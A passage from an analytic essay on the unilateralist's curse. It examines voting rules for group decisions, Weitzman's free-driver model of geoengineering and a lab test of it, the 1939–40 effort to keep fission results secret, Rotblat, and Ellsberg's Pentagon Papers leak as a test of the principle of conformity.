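Majority voting works nearly as well as pooling all the estimates, even though each voter contributes only a yes or a no. It works better than leaving the decision to one person on both kinds of step.

Unanimity almost never lets a harmful step through, but it blocks more than half of the good ones. Its average gain is exactly the same as that of five naive actors. The two rules are symmetric, since unanimity follows the most pessimistic member, as in the spoiler cases, and acting naively follows the most optimistic.

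A stricter rule makes sense if harmful proposals are much more common than good ones, or if people regard a harmful mistake as much worse than a missed opportunity. Simple majority remains the best rule until the harmful side outweighs the good side by about five to one. Beyond that, requiring four votes out of five is better, and unanimity becomes best only at about 150 to one. Some irreversible steps may reach that ratio, which would justify a veto, but a general wish to be careful would justify at most four votes out of five.

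Shared errors weaken all the group procedures. If the correlation between the actors' errors is 0.5, a majority approves the V* = −1 step about 11% of the time, compared with 3% when the errors are independent. A single decision-maker approves it 16% of the time in either case, so voting helps much less than the table suggests.

### Free drivers

In the table, everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about the facts, but countries able to cool the planet may want different temperatures. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) analyses this problem. Cutting emissions is expensive, so countries free-ride and do too little. Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere might cost only around eight billion dollars a year, so any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone. Weitzman calls such a country a "free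 driver". If nobody restrains it, the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone.

A free driver resembles the most optimistic actor in a unilateralist situation, but it may not have made a mistake. Even if every country knew the exact effects of spraying aerosols to cool the planet, the free driver would continue because it wants those effects. Sharing information therefore cannot solve this problem, though voting might.

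In Weitzman's model, each country prefers some level of geoengineering, and its citizens' losses are proportional to the gap between that level and the actual one. He assumes, "somewhat arbitrarily", that each unit of excess does three times as much damage as a unit of shortfall. He then proves that the best level for the world is the one that no vote would change if raising the level took three-quarters of the votes and lowering it took only one-quarter.

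The majority needed to approve more cooling depends on how much more damaging excess is than shortfall. Suppose excess is three times as damaging, so one more unit of cooling benefits each voter who wants more by 1 and harms each voter who wants less by 3. If 70 of 100 voters want more, the group gains 70 and loses 90. If 80 want more, it gains 80 and loses 60. Gains and losses are equal at 75, so the required majority is three-quarters. If excess were four times as damaging, the required majority would be four-fifths, and if excess and shortfall were equally damaging, a simple majority would be best.

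Weitzman suggests a permanent assembly in which countries vote in proportion to their populations, with an executive to carry out its decisions and penalise those who disobey. He calls the proposal naive. The proof relies on everyone having the same three-to-one ratio, and he gives no strong reason to believe they do. He also admits he has no good answer to why a country would join, except to ask what the alternative is. According to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, international rules depend almost entirely on consent, and a country that wants to spray has the least reason to consent. Weitzman thinks agreement may still be slightly easier to reach than on emissions, because the countries don't first have to settle who pays.

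*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory test of his prediction that the keenest country decides for everyone. The experiment ran in six sessions at the University of Bologna, with 24 students in each. Students worked in teams of two, each team representing a country, though the instructions never mentioned climate and used only the word "production". In the main part, six teams shared one total level of production for 15 rounds. Two teams wanted a total of 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10.

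Each team started a round with 150 points. It lost 4 points for every unit it produced and 10 for every unit by which the group's total differed from its own preferred level. The best total for the group was 6, but a team that preferred 10 would gain a net 6 points from each extra unit it produced until the total reached 10. All teams knew these numbers.

Total production averaged 9.8, almost exactly the 10 that the keenest teams wanted, and those teams produced 86% of it. The group as a whole earned 82% of the maximum possible, slightly less than the 87% that theory predicted. The teams that wanted 10 earned about 65% more than those that wanted 2.

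Other sessions let teams undo each other's production at the same cost, as a country might by releasing particles that warm the planet. The average total fell to 5.97, close to the ideal of 6, but the groups did much worse, earning only 34% of the possible points, about half of what theory predicted. Some of the loss came from teams spending points to cancel each other out, and twice as much came from swings in the total, which was at or below zero in about 23% of rounds and at or above 15 in about 16%. All three kinds of team, including those that wanted 2 and 6, earned less than in the sessions without this option. Being able to reverse a step usually makes unilateral action less worrying, but here it made things worse because the teams used it without coordinating.

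Abatayo and colleagues give good evidence that the most eager actor can decide for a group, but they did not test whether honest misjudgment is what makes an actor the most eager, since everybody knew the payoffs. The students in these sessions also could not talk to other teams, make agreements or threaten anything beyond the game, as real governments can. Those options might restrain governments or make the conflict more dangerous.

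Excess and shortfall reduced payoffs equally in the experiment, so a simple majority would have settled on 6, for a group total of 716 points. Weitzman's three-quarters rule would have stopped at 2, because only four of the six teams wanted more, and the group would have earned 652. Free driving should yield 620, which is still more than the 540 the group would have earned under a complete ban. That result depends on the numbers in the experiment, which left out side effects, but it shows that the most eager actor can take a beneficial action too far without making the group worse off than if nobody had acted.

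In further sessions of the same experiment, teams could pay each other to hold back. In theory, the teams that suffered from high production could have bought off the teams that wanted it. But Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues found in *Governing Climate Geoengineering* that payments helped only modestly, especially with several teams involved.

### Who gets a vote

All the voting rules depend on who belongs to the group. Bostrom and colleagues' norms count those able to take the step. Outsiders can often identify that group fairly easily, and its members are the ones whose compliance matters. But the group may be small and unrepresentative. If three actors could take a step and two favour it, the majority approves, even if the step would affect millions of people and nearly all of them oppose it.

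Voting can also give a distorted result when only those able to act take part, because people who think a project is harmful may never become able to carry it out. Suppose twenty governments consider whether to develop a technology whose true value is −1, and each develops it only if its own estimate is positive. On average about three will do so. If those three later vote on whether to use it, they will probably all vote yes, although the other seventeen thought it a bad idea from the start. The vote would not remove the curse, even though it would look like a collective judgment.

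The working paper also gives the example of a criminal cartel that any one boss can wreck by walking out. If the bosses followed the principle of conformity among themselves, the cartel would become more stable and society would be worse off. The principle helps any group to coordinate, including groups that outsiders would prefer to see break up.

One alternative is to limit the vote to people competent to judge. That improves the average vote, but somebody has to decide who is competent, and experts in a technology often have a career invested in it. The gain in accuracy may also be smaller than expected. In the model, a majority of five actors who are each right 84% of the time is right 97% of the time. A majority of 101 people who are each right only 60% of the time would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent. But members of the public often get their information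 from the same few places, so their errors probably overlap a good deal, which would lower that figure.

Another option is to include everyone the action would affect in the decision. This is the most democratic option, and Weitzman's assembly comes close to it by weighting votes by population. Under his rule, China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's people, could block any increase in geoengineering or force a reduction. The rule protects them from a free driver elsewhere, but it also lets two governments overrule the majority, and governments do not always vote as their citizens would.

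Secrecy also makes voting difficult, because the public can't vote on whether to publish a dangerous discovery without learning what it is. In a note to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts could imagine a public that knew the secret and ask whether a majority would want it released into the actual world, where few people know it. This test may change the verdict in cases such as the leak of the Pentagon Papers. But the experts would be guessing what others think, and an optimistic expert will tend to imagine an optimistic public.

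It can also make sense to exclude some capable actors from the vote. Suppose four of five nations promise to obey a vote on geoengineering, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to spray whatever the result. Letting it vote seems unfair, since only the others have given up any freedom. Excluding it might also encourage other nations to make the promise, but would not stop the fifth from spraying.

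These disputes start well before anyone votes on using a technology. *Towards legitimacy of the solar geoengineering research enterprise* describes a relatively small group of researchers and funders, mostly in industrialised countries, who are pressing for outdoor experiments. It recommends that they submit their proposals to legitimate review by society. Experiments may be harmless in themselves, but they help determine who will be able to act later, and so who would get a vote if voting were limited to those able to act.

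Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. The democratic objection is serious and is strongest when people want different things. When they share a goal but disagree about facts, a small, well-informed electorate can be a reasonable substitute for a large one, as long as it includes people who considered the step and decided against acquiring the means to take it.

### What institutions already manage

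In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), a short reply to the 2016 article, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong accepts the argument but questions how often anyone needs these rules. He thinks society already deals with most of the cases the argument describes. A single city, he thinks, is very unlikely to start cooling the planet over the objections of the rest of the world. He expects long and tedious negotiations instead, like those over pollution, until the powerful parties at least grudgingly accept a result. Countries began such negotiations to solve coordination problems, but the talks also make governments share information and compare estimates.

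Armstrong connects this with the view, associated with the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, that traditions and institutions contain a collective wisdom that individuals lack. He makes the more modest claim that institutions adapt to past problems, so people within them don't all have to reason perfectly.

Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who uses a computer to search for malaria drugs and finds a promising molecule that may have side effects. Many rival researchers are making similar searches, so the most optimistic one may well be wrong about this molecule. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass it on anyway, because drug development has many later stages for finding side effects. Similarly, a market economy benefits when entrepreneurs try business ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most people are usually right.

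These examples are persuasive because a later check exists. Advancing a molecule to the next stage doesn't put it in anyone's body, and a failed business mostly harms its backers. In the model's terms, the optimist only puts a proposal before the next judge. A researcher who publishes a dangerous method has no later check. Armstrong's argument therefore works best where the step is not really unilateral, and he identifies three areas where individuals do need to worry about the curse.

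Societies prepare badly for tail risks, meaning small chances of extreme harm, because such disasters are rare and memories fade. Armstrong cites research that gives flu viruses new abilities. Its defenders relied on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general arguments about the value of knowledge, safeguards that had developed for ordinary research. There is also little data on extreme events, so estimates depend heavily on the choice of model and will differ widely between actors, which makes the curse worse.

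When regulation is weak, more of the responsibility falls on companies. Governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to control pollution, and manufacturers added lead to petrol with disastrous results. Armstrong argues that the designer should have taken much more care because nobody was in a position to catch the mistake. Responsibility also falls back on companies when a regulator is corrupt or has been captured by the industry it oversees. But a firm that profits from a product may not look very hard for reasons to hold it back, and the principle of conformity is meant for actors who care about the common good.

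New technologies are often unregulated, which Armstrong thinks matters little if a government or the manufacturer can quickly correct a problem afterwards. He worries more about a very large technology company that could bring an innovation to a huge number of people at once. If the product became popular but harmed a large group, for instance by automating their profession, governments would be unlikely to take it away. Such a company should not rely on its own first judgment, though Armstrong does not say it must refrain. He thinks all three conditions hold at once for future artificial intelligence, as opposed to the systems of 2016.

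Geoengineering, his example of a problem that institutions would handle, so far only partly supports his optimism. Mongabay's *Geoengineering gains momentum but governance is lacking, critics say* (2024) reports that the United Nations had taken no concrete action towards a treaty. In a 2021 resolution, the General Assembly asked states to modify the atmosphere only "with prudence and caution", without mentioning geoengineering by name. Many people regard a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which concerns geoengineering that could harm biodiversity, as a moratorium in practice. A government that wanted to defer to existing institutions could reasonably read these texts as a reason to hold back, but no body has the power to stop a government that wanted to spray. That government's restraint would depend on what other countries might do in response.

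## Keeping nuclear fission secret, 1939–1940

The physicists who studied uranium in 1939, like governments weighing geoengineering, answered to no body that could make them wait. Any laboratory could publish a new result, and nobody could make it secret again. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution and now lived in New York, tried to persuade the laboratories to withhold their results together. His attempt failed in April 1939. A little over a year later, American physicists achieved much of what he had wanted by other means.

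In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. If each split also releases neutrons, and enough of those split other nuclei, the reaction sustains itself and might release enough energy for a bomb. Szilard therefore wanted to keep Germany from learning any results about the released neutrons.

### Szilard's proposal

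According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists thought, correctly, that his proposed reaction was unworkable, and they suspected he was after money because he had patented the idea. Szilard predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late.

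Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, was no more receptive in January 1939, and his first response was "Nuts!" In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that he and a colleague, Isidor Rabi, went to ask him why. Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing the danger down and to Szilard meant assuming the worst.

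On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was studying fission in Paris with Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski. Szilard warned of bombs that would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments" and asked whether physicists should stop publishing on fission. But he called the letter merely a precaution and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie. He mentioned that he was working on fission but said nothing about secrecy.

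By mid-March two teams at Columbia had detected the neutrons and estimated that each fission released about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that "after all this is a democracy" and that he would accept the majority's wish. He arranged for the journal to delay the papers.

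Almost at once they learned that Joliot's group had reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Szilard's promised cable had not arrived after several weeks, and Kowarski recalled that the French assumed he had dropped the idea of secrecy. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons fission releases. He argued that if Columbia kept its results secret, Joliot would eventually have to agree to secrecy too, because Columbia could read his results but he could not read theirs. Fermi and Szilard left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

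While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends kept recruiting. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled his friend Halban in Paris and Patrick Blackett in Britain. He proposed that authors submit papers as usual, to record who had made a discovery first, but that journals delay printing them until they were sure no harm would follow. Meanwhile, authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

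Blackett and his colleague John Cockcroft promised their support. A group in Washington that had also detected neutrons agreed to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the effort. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted both that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep the results from military experts. He cooperated anyway and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to delay publication. Of the main groups Szilard hoped to include, only the French had not yet agreed.

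### Joliot's reasons

Around 5 April the French cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because Science Service, an American news agency, had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned delayed neutrons, a harmless side effect, and that the Washington group was now cooperating. Joliot replied that he had studied the question and thought it best to publish.

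In a letter to Szilard on 19 April, he wrote that the request had embarrassed him, since he was certainly one of the first to understand the reasons for it. He said he had turned it down only because his group and the people Szilard had warned were not the only ones working on the question, and because scientific journals and newspapers in France and abroad had quickly and clearly explained what fission might mean for energy. He supported an agreement in principle, but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the subject.

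Weart adds less lofty reasons for the French refusal, drawing on the later recollections of Joliot's collaborators. The French feared that rivals would publish first, which might make it harder to raise money for nuclear power, which they considered much closer than a bomb. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two Central European refugees were promoting, though a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have convinced them. Joliot also disliked secrecy in principle. The collaborators were recalling events long past, but their account is compatible with Joliot's letter, since he had good reason to leave money and priority out of a polite reply.

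Joliot's refusal did not quite settle whether Columbia would publish. Rabi had visited Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber already knew Columbia's results, and concluded that they were no longer secret. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, under a pledge of secrecy. According to Szilard, Rabi's mistake led Pegram to decide to publish.

### After the April paper

On 7 April the French sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The journal printed it on 22 April, a week after the Columbia papers appeared. The true figure is about 2.5, but many physicists who read the paper decided that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

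In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French publication set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

So publication had the effect Szilard feared, but it also alerted one of Germany's future enemies. Secrecy might have delayed the German letters, though probably not for long, since fission was a German discovery and the March note in *Nature* was already public. Szilard wrote to Joliot in July that nobody had yet raised the really dangerous questions, and that physicists might still establish "a sort of second line of defense".

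### Control at the journals

After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans and Soviets continued. The American government had set up a committee on uranium but left secrecy to the physicists. Szilard started with his own work, asking the *Physical Review* in February 1940 to hold his paper arguing that a nuclear reactor could probably work. The editor, Tate (1940), confirmed that the journal would wait for Szilard's permission to publish.

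Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had meanwhile been measuring how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and they found that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had decided in favor of publishing a year earlier, now asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, and he did.

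In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that ordinary uranium would absorb neutrons in a reactor and turn into a new element, now called plutonium, that could undergo fission. Weart calls the paper a prescription for the easiest route to a bomb, although Turner had not realised this. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made element 93, neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons, the first step in Turner's process. They had not connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the letter's appearance.

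Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already proposed that spring that a division of the National Research Council, an American scientific body, screen papers before publication. He became head of a subcommittee on uranium and wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, an editor who doubted whether a paper should appear sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to the other members and reported their verdict. Breit expected to publish withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit, so authors would not have to lose credit by waiting.

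In an interview with Weart (AIP, *Gregory Breit*, 1975), Breit recalled that some members of the division were sceptical, and that he left Szilard off his list of advisers because of prejudice against him. The editors still agreed to the plan. As France was falling to the German army, Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis".

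The system soon held back more than borderline papers. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted two letters on element 94 in early 1941, and the *Physical Review* did not print them until after the war (APS News, 2024). Smyth praises American scientists for cooperating fully with a purely voluntary scheme. He also notes that most physicists were soon doing war work, which left the committee almost nothing to screen.

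### What secrecy changed

The strongest argument for secrecy concerns graphite. In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen wrongly reported that carbon absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor. German researchers gave up on it and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks that if Fermi's figure for carbon had been published, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". His caution is justified, because Fermi's silence only left the Germans' own error uncorrected, and a working reactor would still have left them a long way from a bomb.

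Secrecy also misled allies. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 favoured deuterium as a moderator, and the British followed them and came to regard graphite as an unlikely choice. Withholding Turner's paper did not keep the idea of plutonium from others. Smyth reports that by December 1940 Cockcroft was suggesting that the Americans investigate it.

Missing papers can give information away. According to Scientific Russia's anniversary article *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942, while serving in the army, that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from recent foreign journals. Flerov, who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one. TIME also reported that American scientific bodies had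 announced voluntary censorship, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

Flerov's inference was correct, but it is less clear how much his letter mattered, and the Soviet government probably did not depend on it. In *Bomb geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg attribute the Kremlin's greater interest to secret intelligence that Britain and the United States were launching large programmes, received soon after the German invasion of June 1941. The anniversary article itself says that the authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

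### How well the curse explains the failure

In 1939 only the French laboratory and Columbia's were doing experiments to count neutrons, though the French imagined laboratories everywhere racing to do the same. The unilateralist's curse is fairly weak with two actors, so the number of actors alone doesn't explain why the agreement failed.

Joliot, Fermi and Bohr all doubted that anyone would build a bomb soon, but Fermi and Bohr deferred anyway, much as Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Joliot differed mainly in what he expected other people to do. He made a replacement argument, that restraint is pointless because someone else will soon take the same step. He was wrong about how many rivals he had, though right that the pact left out German and Soviet scientists, who surely understood why the neutrons mattered. Better information about Columbia's intentions might have changed his mind, but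 Szilard supplied it late and without Fermi's name on it.

Szilard's plan also needed everyone's consent, so Joliot could block it by refusing. Breit's committee fixed this in America by letting editors, rather than authors, decide whether to publish. It could also have caught the letter on element 93, which a promise among physicists would have missed because its authors did not know it was dangerous. But the method worked because nearly all the relevant papers passed through a few journals, and because the war had changed the minds of physicists like Lawrence and stopped the French from publishing. It would not have stopped the article on the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*, which is a political magazine.

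### Joseph Rotblat

Bostrom and colleagues give a possible example of the curse from the same months. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that fission released more neutrons than it used up, and realized that this could lead to an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, confided in colleagues, and thereby "unilaterally triggered" the British project.

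That wording probably gives Rotblat too much credit. CERN Courier reports that he had already told the physicist Wertenstein in Warsaw in August 1939, before the war. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical page from the US Department of Energy, says he raised the matter that November with James Chadwick, the senior physicist at Liverpool. Three days later Chadwick told him they would go ahead with the research. By then Thomson had already warned the government. Rotblat had also told colleagues in confidence, not the public, and Chadwick could have refused to go ahead.

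In a passage quoted by Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, Rotblat explained that he had never meant the bomb to be used, even against Germany, only to deter Germany from using one. He joined the American project at Los Alamos in 1944, and the enormous effort he saw there made him doubt that Germany could match it during a war. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* (1989), he said that fear of the Germans was his only reason for working on the bomb. According to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he stayed because he couldn't rule out a German shortcut, and resigned late in 1944 when he learned that the Germans had long since abandoned their project. Bostrom and colleagues write that he came to think he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that America would use the bomb offensively.

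Deferring to other physicists would have done little to correct the first of those errors, because many of them shared it. Szilard and Wigner feared a German bomb enough to enlist Albert Einstein, whose letter helped bring the matter to President Roosevelt's attention in 1939. In April 1940 Szilard drafted letters to Joliot citing reports that Germany had stopped publishing on uranium and was working on it in secret. The reports were accurate, but the secrecy also hid how little progress the Germans were making.

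## The Pentagon Papers: a unilateral act that many approve

Unlike Rotblat, who confided in a few fellow physicists, the American defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg gave the Pentagon Papers to a newspaper in 1971, and they soon became public. Others who could have leaked them did not, so his leak looks like a clear case of one person overriding a group. Many people nevertheless think he was right, which makes his leak the most awkward example for the principle of conformity.

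### What Ellsberg did

In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, commissioned a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers* (2007), 36 analysts produced 47 volumes totaling about 7,000 pages. The Pentagon made only 15 copies. Two went to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the military, and nobody could read them there without the consent of two of the three officials who had deposited them.

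Ellsberg had been a Marine officer and a Pentagon strategist, served in Vietnam as a civilian, and written part of the study. In 1969 he read all of it at RAND. *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Kobrick, 2019) lists some of the study's contents. For example, President Johnson's administration had decided by September 1964 that it would have to bomb North Vietnam, while Johnson was campaigning for election as the candidate of restraint.

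That October Ellsberg began photocopying the study at night with a former colleague, Anthony Russo. Before going to the press, he urged Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, to read the study, and he offered it to several members of Congress who opposed the war. *Daniel Ellsberg’s Relations with Neil Sheehan, as Told in “Secrets”*, a chapter of his memoir, describes two of the refusals. Senator George McGovern agreed to use the papers, then changed his mind because a friend told him that a presidential candidate couldn't do that. Senator Charles Mathias wanted documents that would embarrass Nixon, not Nixon's predecessors. Both senators had pointed out to Ellsberg that the Constitution protected them from questioning about what they disclosed in Congress.

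In March 1971 Ellsberg showed the papers to Neil Sheehan, a reporter at *The New York Times*. He let Sheehan take notes but not a copy, because he first wanted an assurance that the *Times* would print much of the material. Sheehan copied the papers anyway. The Intercept (2023) reports that he lied to Ellsberg and told his bureau chief on 23 March, "I got it all." The newspaper therefore made the final decision to publish, although its lawyers had warned of prosecution. Ellsberg had withheld four volumes on diplomacy between 1964 and 1968 so that nobody could accuse him of harming the peace talks.

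The first article appeared on 13 June. Two days later a judge temporarily stopped the series, and Ellsberg, by then in hiding, passed copies to *The Washington Post*. When the courts stopped the *Post* as well, more than a dozen other papers took over. On 30 June the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying its attempt to prevent publication.

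According to Kobrick, the justices in the majority gave different reasons. Justices Black and Douglas thought the government could never block publication in advance. Justice Brennan would have allowed it only to prevent a disaster comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. Justices White and Stewart thought blocking publication was sometimes lawful, but saw no proof of irreparable harm in this case. The dissenters thought the courts had moved too fast, and Chief Justice Burger noted that the *Times* had held the papers for three months while the judges had only days.

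None of this settled whether Ellsberg should have leaked the study. Several justices said the government could still prosecute the newspapers. Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison, but a judge dismissed the charges in May 1973 because of the government's misconduct, so no court ever decided whether the leak was a crime. A secret White House unit had burgled the office of his psychiatrist, and the FBI had illegally recorded Ellsberg's conversations.

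### Why an imagined vote would have forbidden it

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors who can't consult each other imagine a majority vote and follow its result. Ellsberg would probably have had to keep the papers secret under this rule, because most of his peers, they write, "presumably" did not think a leak would serve the common good.

Nobody polled the 36 analysts who worked on the study, but the evidence also suggests that a majority would not have voted to publish it. Half were serving officers, a quarter federal civilians and a quarter professional scholars. If every civilian and scholar had voted to publish and every officer had voted against, the vote would have tied 18 to 18. Leslie Gelb, who directed the study, said in a 2018 On the Media interview, *What The Press Missed About the Pentagon Papers*, that very few people in the Pentagon, the State Department or the White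 House opposed the war outright. Even fewer would have wanted to leak a secret history of it.

Deferring to existing institutions would have given a less clear answer. Ellsberg faced prison under the law for leaking the papers, but the Supreme Court allowed the newspapers to print them. Under this norm, Ellsberg should have stopped and the newspapers should have continued, although the disclosure required both the leak and its publication.

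A strategic actor would also consider what the others' silence meant. It was weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of people with access, because most of them had read only parts of the study. In March 1971 a *Boston Globe* reporter could find only three people who had read every word: Ellsberg, Gelb and Morton Halperin, who had supervised the project. All three wanted the United States to withdraw quickly from Vietnam.

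Many of the others may never have considered leaking. Ellsberg said in Index on Censorship's *Daniel Ellsberg* (2021) that whistleblowers' colleagues usually know about the wrongdoing and think it should come out, but don't ask themselves whether they should be the one to tell. He said in WNYC Studios' *The Legacy of Daniel Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers* that he and other conscientious officials had themselves kept quiet about the deception for far too long.

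Ellsberg had an obvious reason to see his colleagues' silence as timidity, but timidity doesn't explain everyone's silence. Gelb and Halperin had read everything, agreed with him about the war and had left the government, yet neither of them leaked the study. When Gelb learned that the *Times* was about to publish, he first worried that readers would mistake the papers for a definitive history and conclude that the war was all about lying, when officials had mostly believed in it. Although the three agreed about the war, they might well have voted two to one against the leak.

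### The objection from history

Ellsberg is one example of a wider problem with the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues admit that if one "backtests" the principle on history, it is not clear that following it would have made the world better. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whose contemporaries were hostile and whose institutions tried to stop them.

Bostrom and colleagues put this more sharply in their 2013 draft, where they wrote that the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the earth goes round the sun. They called this implication embarrassing. In a note they offered the partial defence that perhaps few others could have done what Galileo did and that some of those involved may not have been pursuing the common good. The 2016 article omits Galileo but keeps Ellsberg.

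*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, takes the objection further by adding four examples to Ellsberg's. Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in the 1840s, against much medical opinion. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Oskar Schindler protected Jewish workers from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman led enslaved people to freedom.

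The writer's main argument, which doesn't depend on the list, is that a general rule in favour of conformity would add to the obstacles that already hold people back. People tend to conform, as in Solomon Asch's experiments, where many participants repeated a group's plainly wrong answer about the length of a line. Loyalty to friends and factions also holds people back, and societies punish dissenters with prison, lawsuits or lost promotions. Finding a better way of doing things is also hard to begin with. Where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, the writer thinks people already understand the danger, and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The writer therefore argues that anyone who wants to stop a particular step should point to the specific harm it would do.

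The four examples are weaker than the argument. Petrov acted alone, but he helped prevent an irreversible step, and a cautious person would want more officers like him. Semmelweis fits the unilateralist's situation fairly well, since his opponents disagreed with him about the facts. But hospitals could count deaths to see whether handwashing worked, and stop if it didn't. Schindler and Tubman were trying to prevent harm that their opponents wanted to continue, so neither was the optimist in a group of well-meaning people.

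Excluding every embarrassing case as impure would make it impossible to test the principle against history. The same standard would also exclude Austin, who wanted rabbits to shoot and is the clearest historical failure that Bostrom and colleagues offer, so history would provide little evidence for or against the principle.

### Four replies

Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that unilateral action may only seem to have a good record. People may remember it better when it worked out well, perhaps because the successes were more extreme, though less frequent, than the failures. This is plausible, but it supports the critics as much as it answers them, because a rare success can outweigh many failures. Nine failures that each do 1 unit of harm and one success that does 20 units of good leave the world better off by 11. To defend the principle this way, one would have to show that the forgotten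 failures did more harm than the famous successes did good, and nobody has added them up. People also remember some failures, as Austin's reputation shows.

A commenter on the LessWrong post points out a more serious weakness in the historical record. Most past initiatives could do only limited damage, while some modern technologies could do irreversible global harm. Another commenter replies that people in every age could have said this about their own time. That is true, but a mistaken astronomer or an unpopular doctor in an earlier century could not have spread a new disease across the world. A good average record for books, discoveries and reforms is therefore a poor guide to actions that could cause irreversible global harm.

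The reply that humanity may have been lucky appears only in the 2013 draft. A gambler can be irrationally confident about a roll of the dice and still win, and humanity may likewise have benefited from people acting alone more often than was wise. One objection is that such luck is unlikely to last over many bets. Bostrom and colleagues respond that the bets may not have been separate, because people who defied authority in many places may in effect have made one large bet that science and innovation would turn out well.

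Suppose a gambler makes a hundred equal bets at even odds, each with a 40% chance of winning. If the bets are independent, he finishes ahead less than 2% of the time, but if a single throw decides them all, he finishes ahead 40% of the time. So the luck reply could be right, but it is almost impossible to check, because a single win looks the same whether the bet was foolish or sensible. A critic can just as easily say that the bet was sensible from the start.

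The third reply is that other pressures to conform may have been so strong that the curse usefully offset them. People today should still adopt the principle if past dissenters were merely lucky, but if the old pressures persist, removing the curse could make things worse.

In the model, a personal penalty for acting works much like a higher threshold. Suppose five actors fear punishment enough to act only on estimates above 2. At least one of them will take a step worth +1 about 58% of the time, and a step worth −1 less than 1% of the time. If they then raised their threshold by another 1.13, the right amount for five actors with no fear of punishment, at least one would take the +1 step only about 8% of the time.

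The principle does not require this, because these five have no remaining bias towards acting. The LessWrong writer is objecting to a cruder rule than the one Bostrom and colleagues propose. But people are more likely to remember the cruder rule, and they can't easily measure how cautious their group already is.

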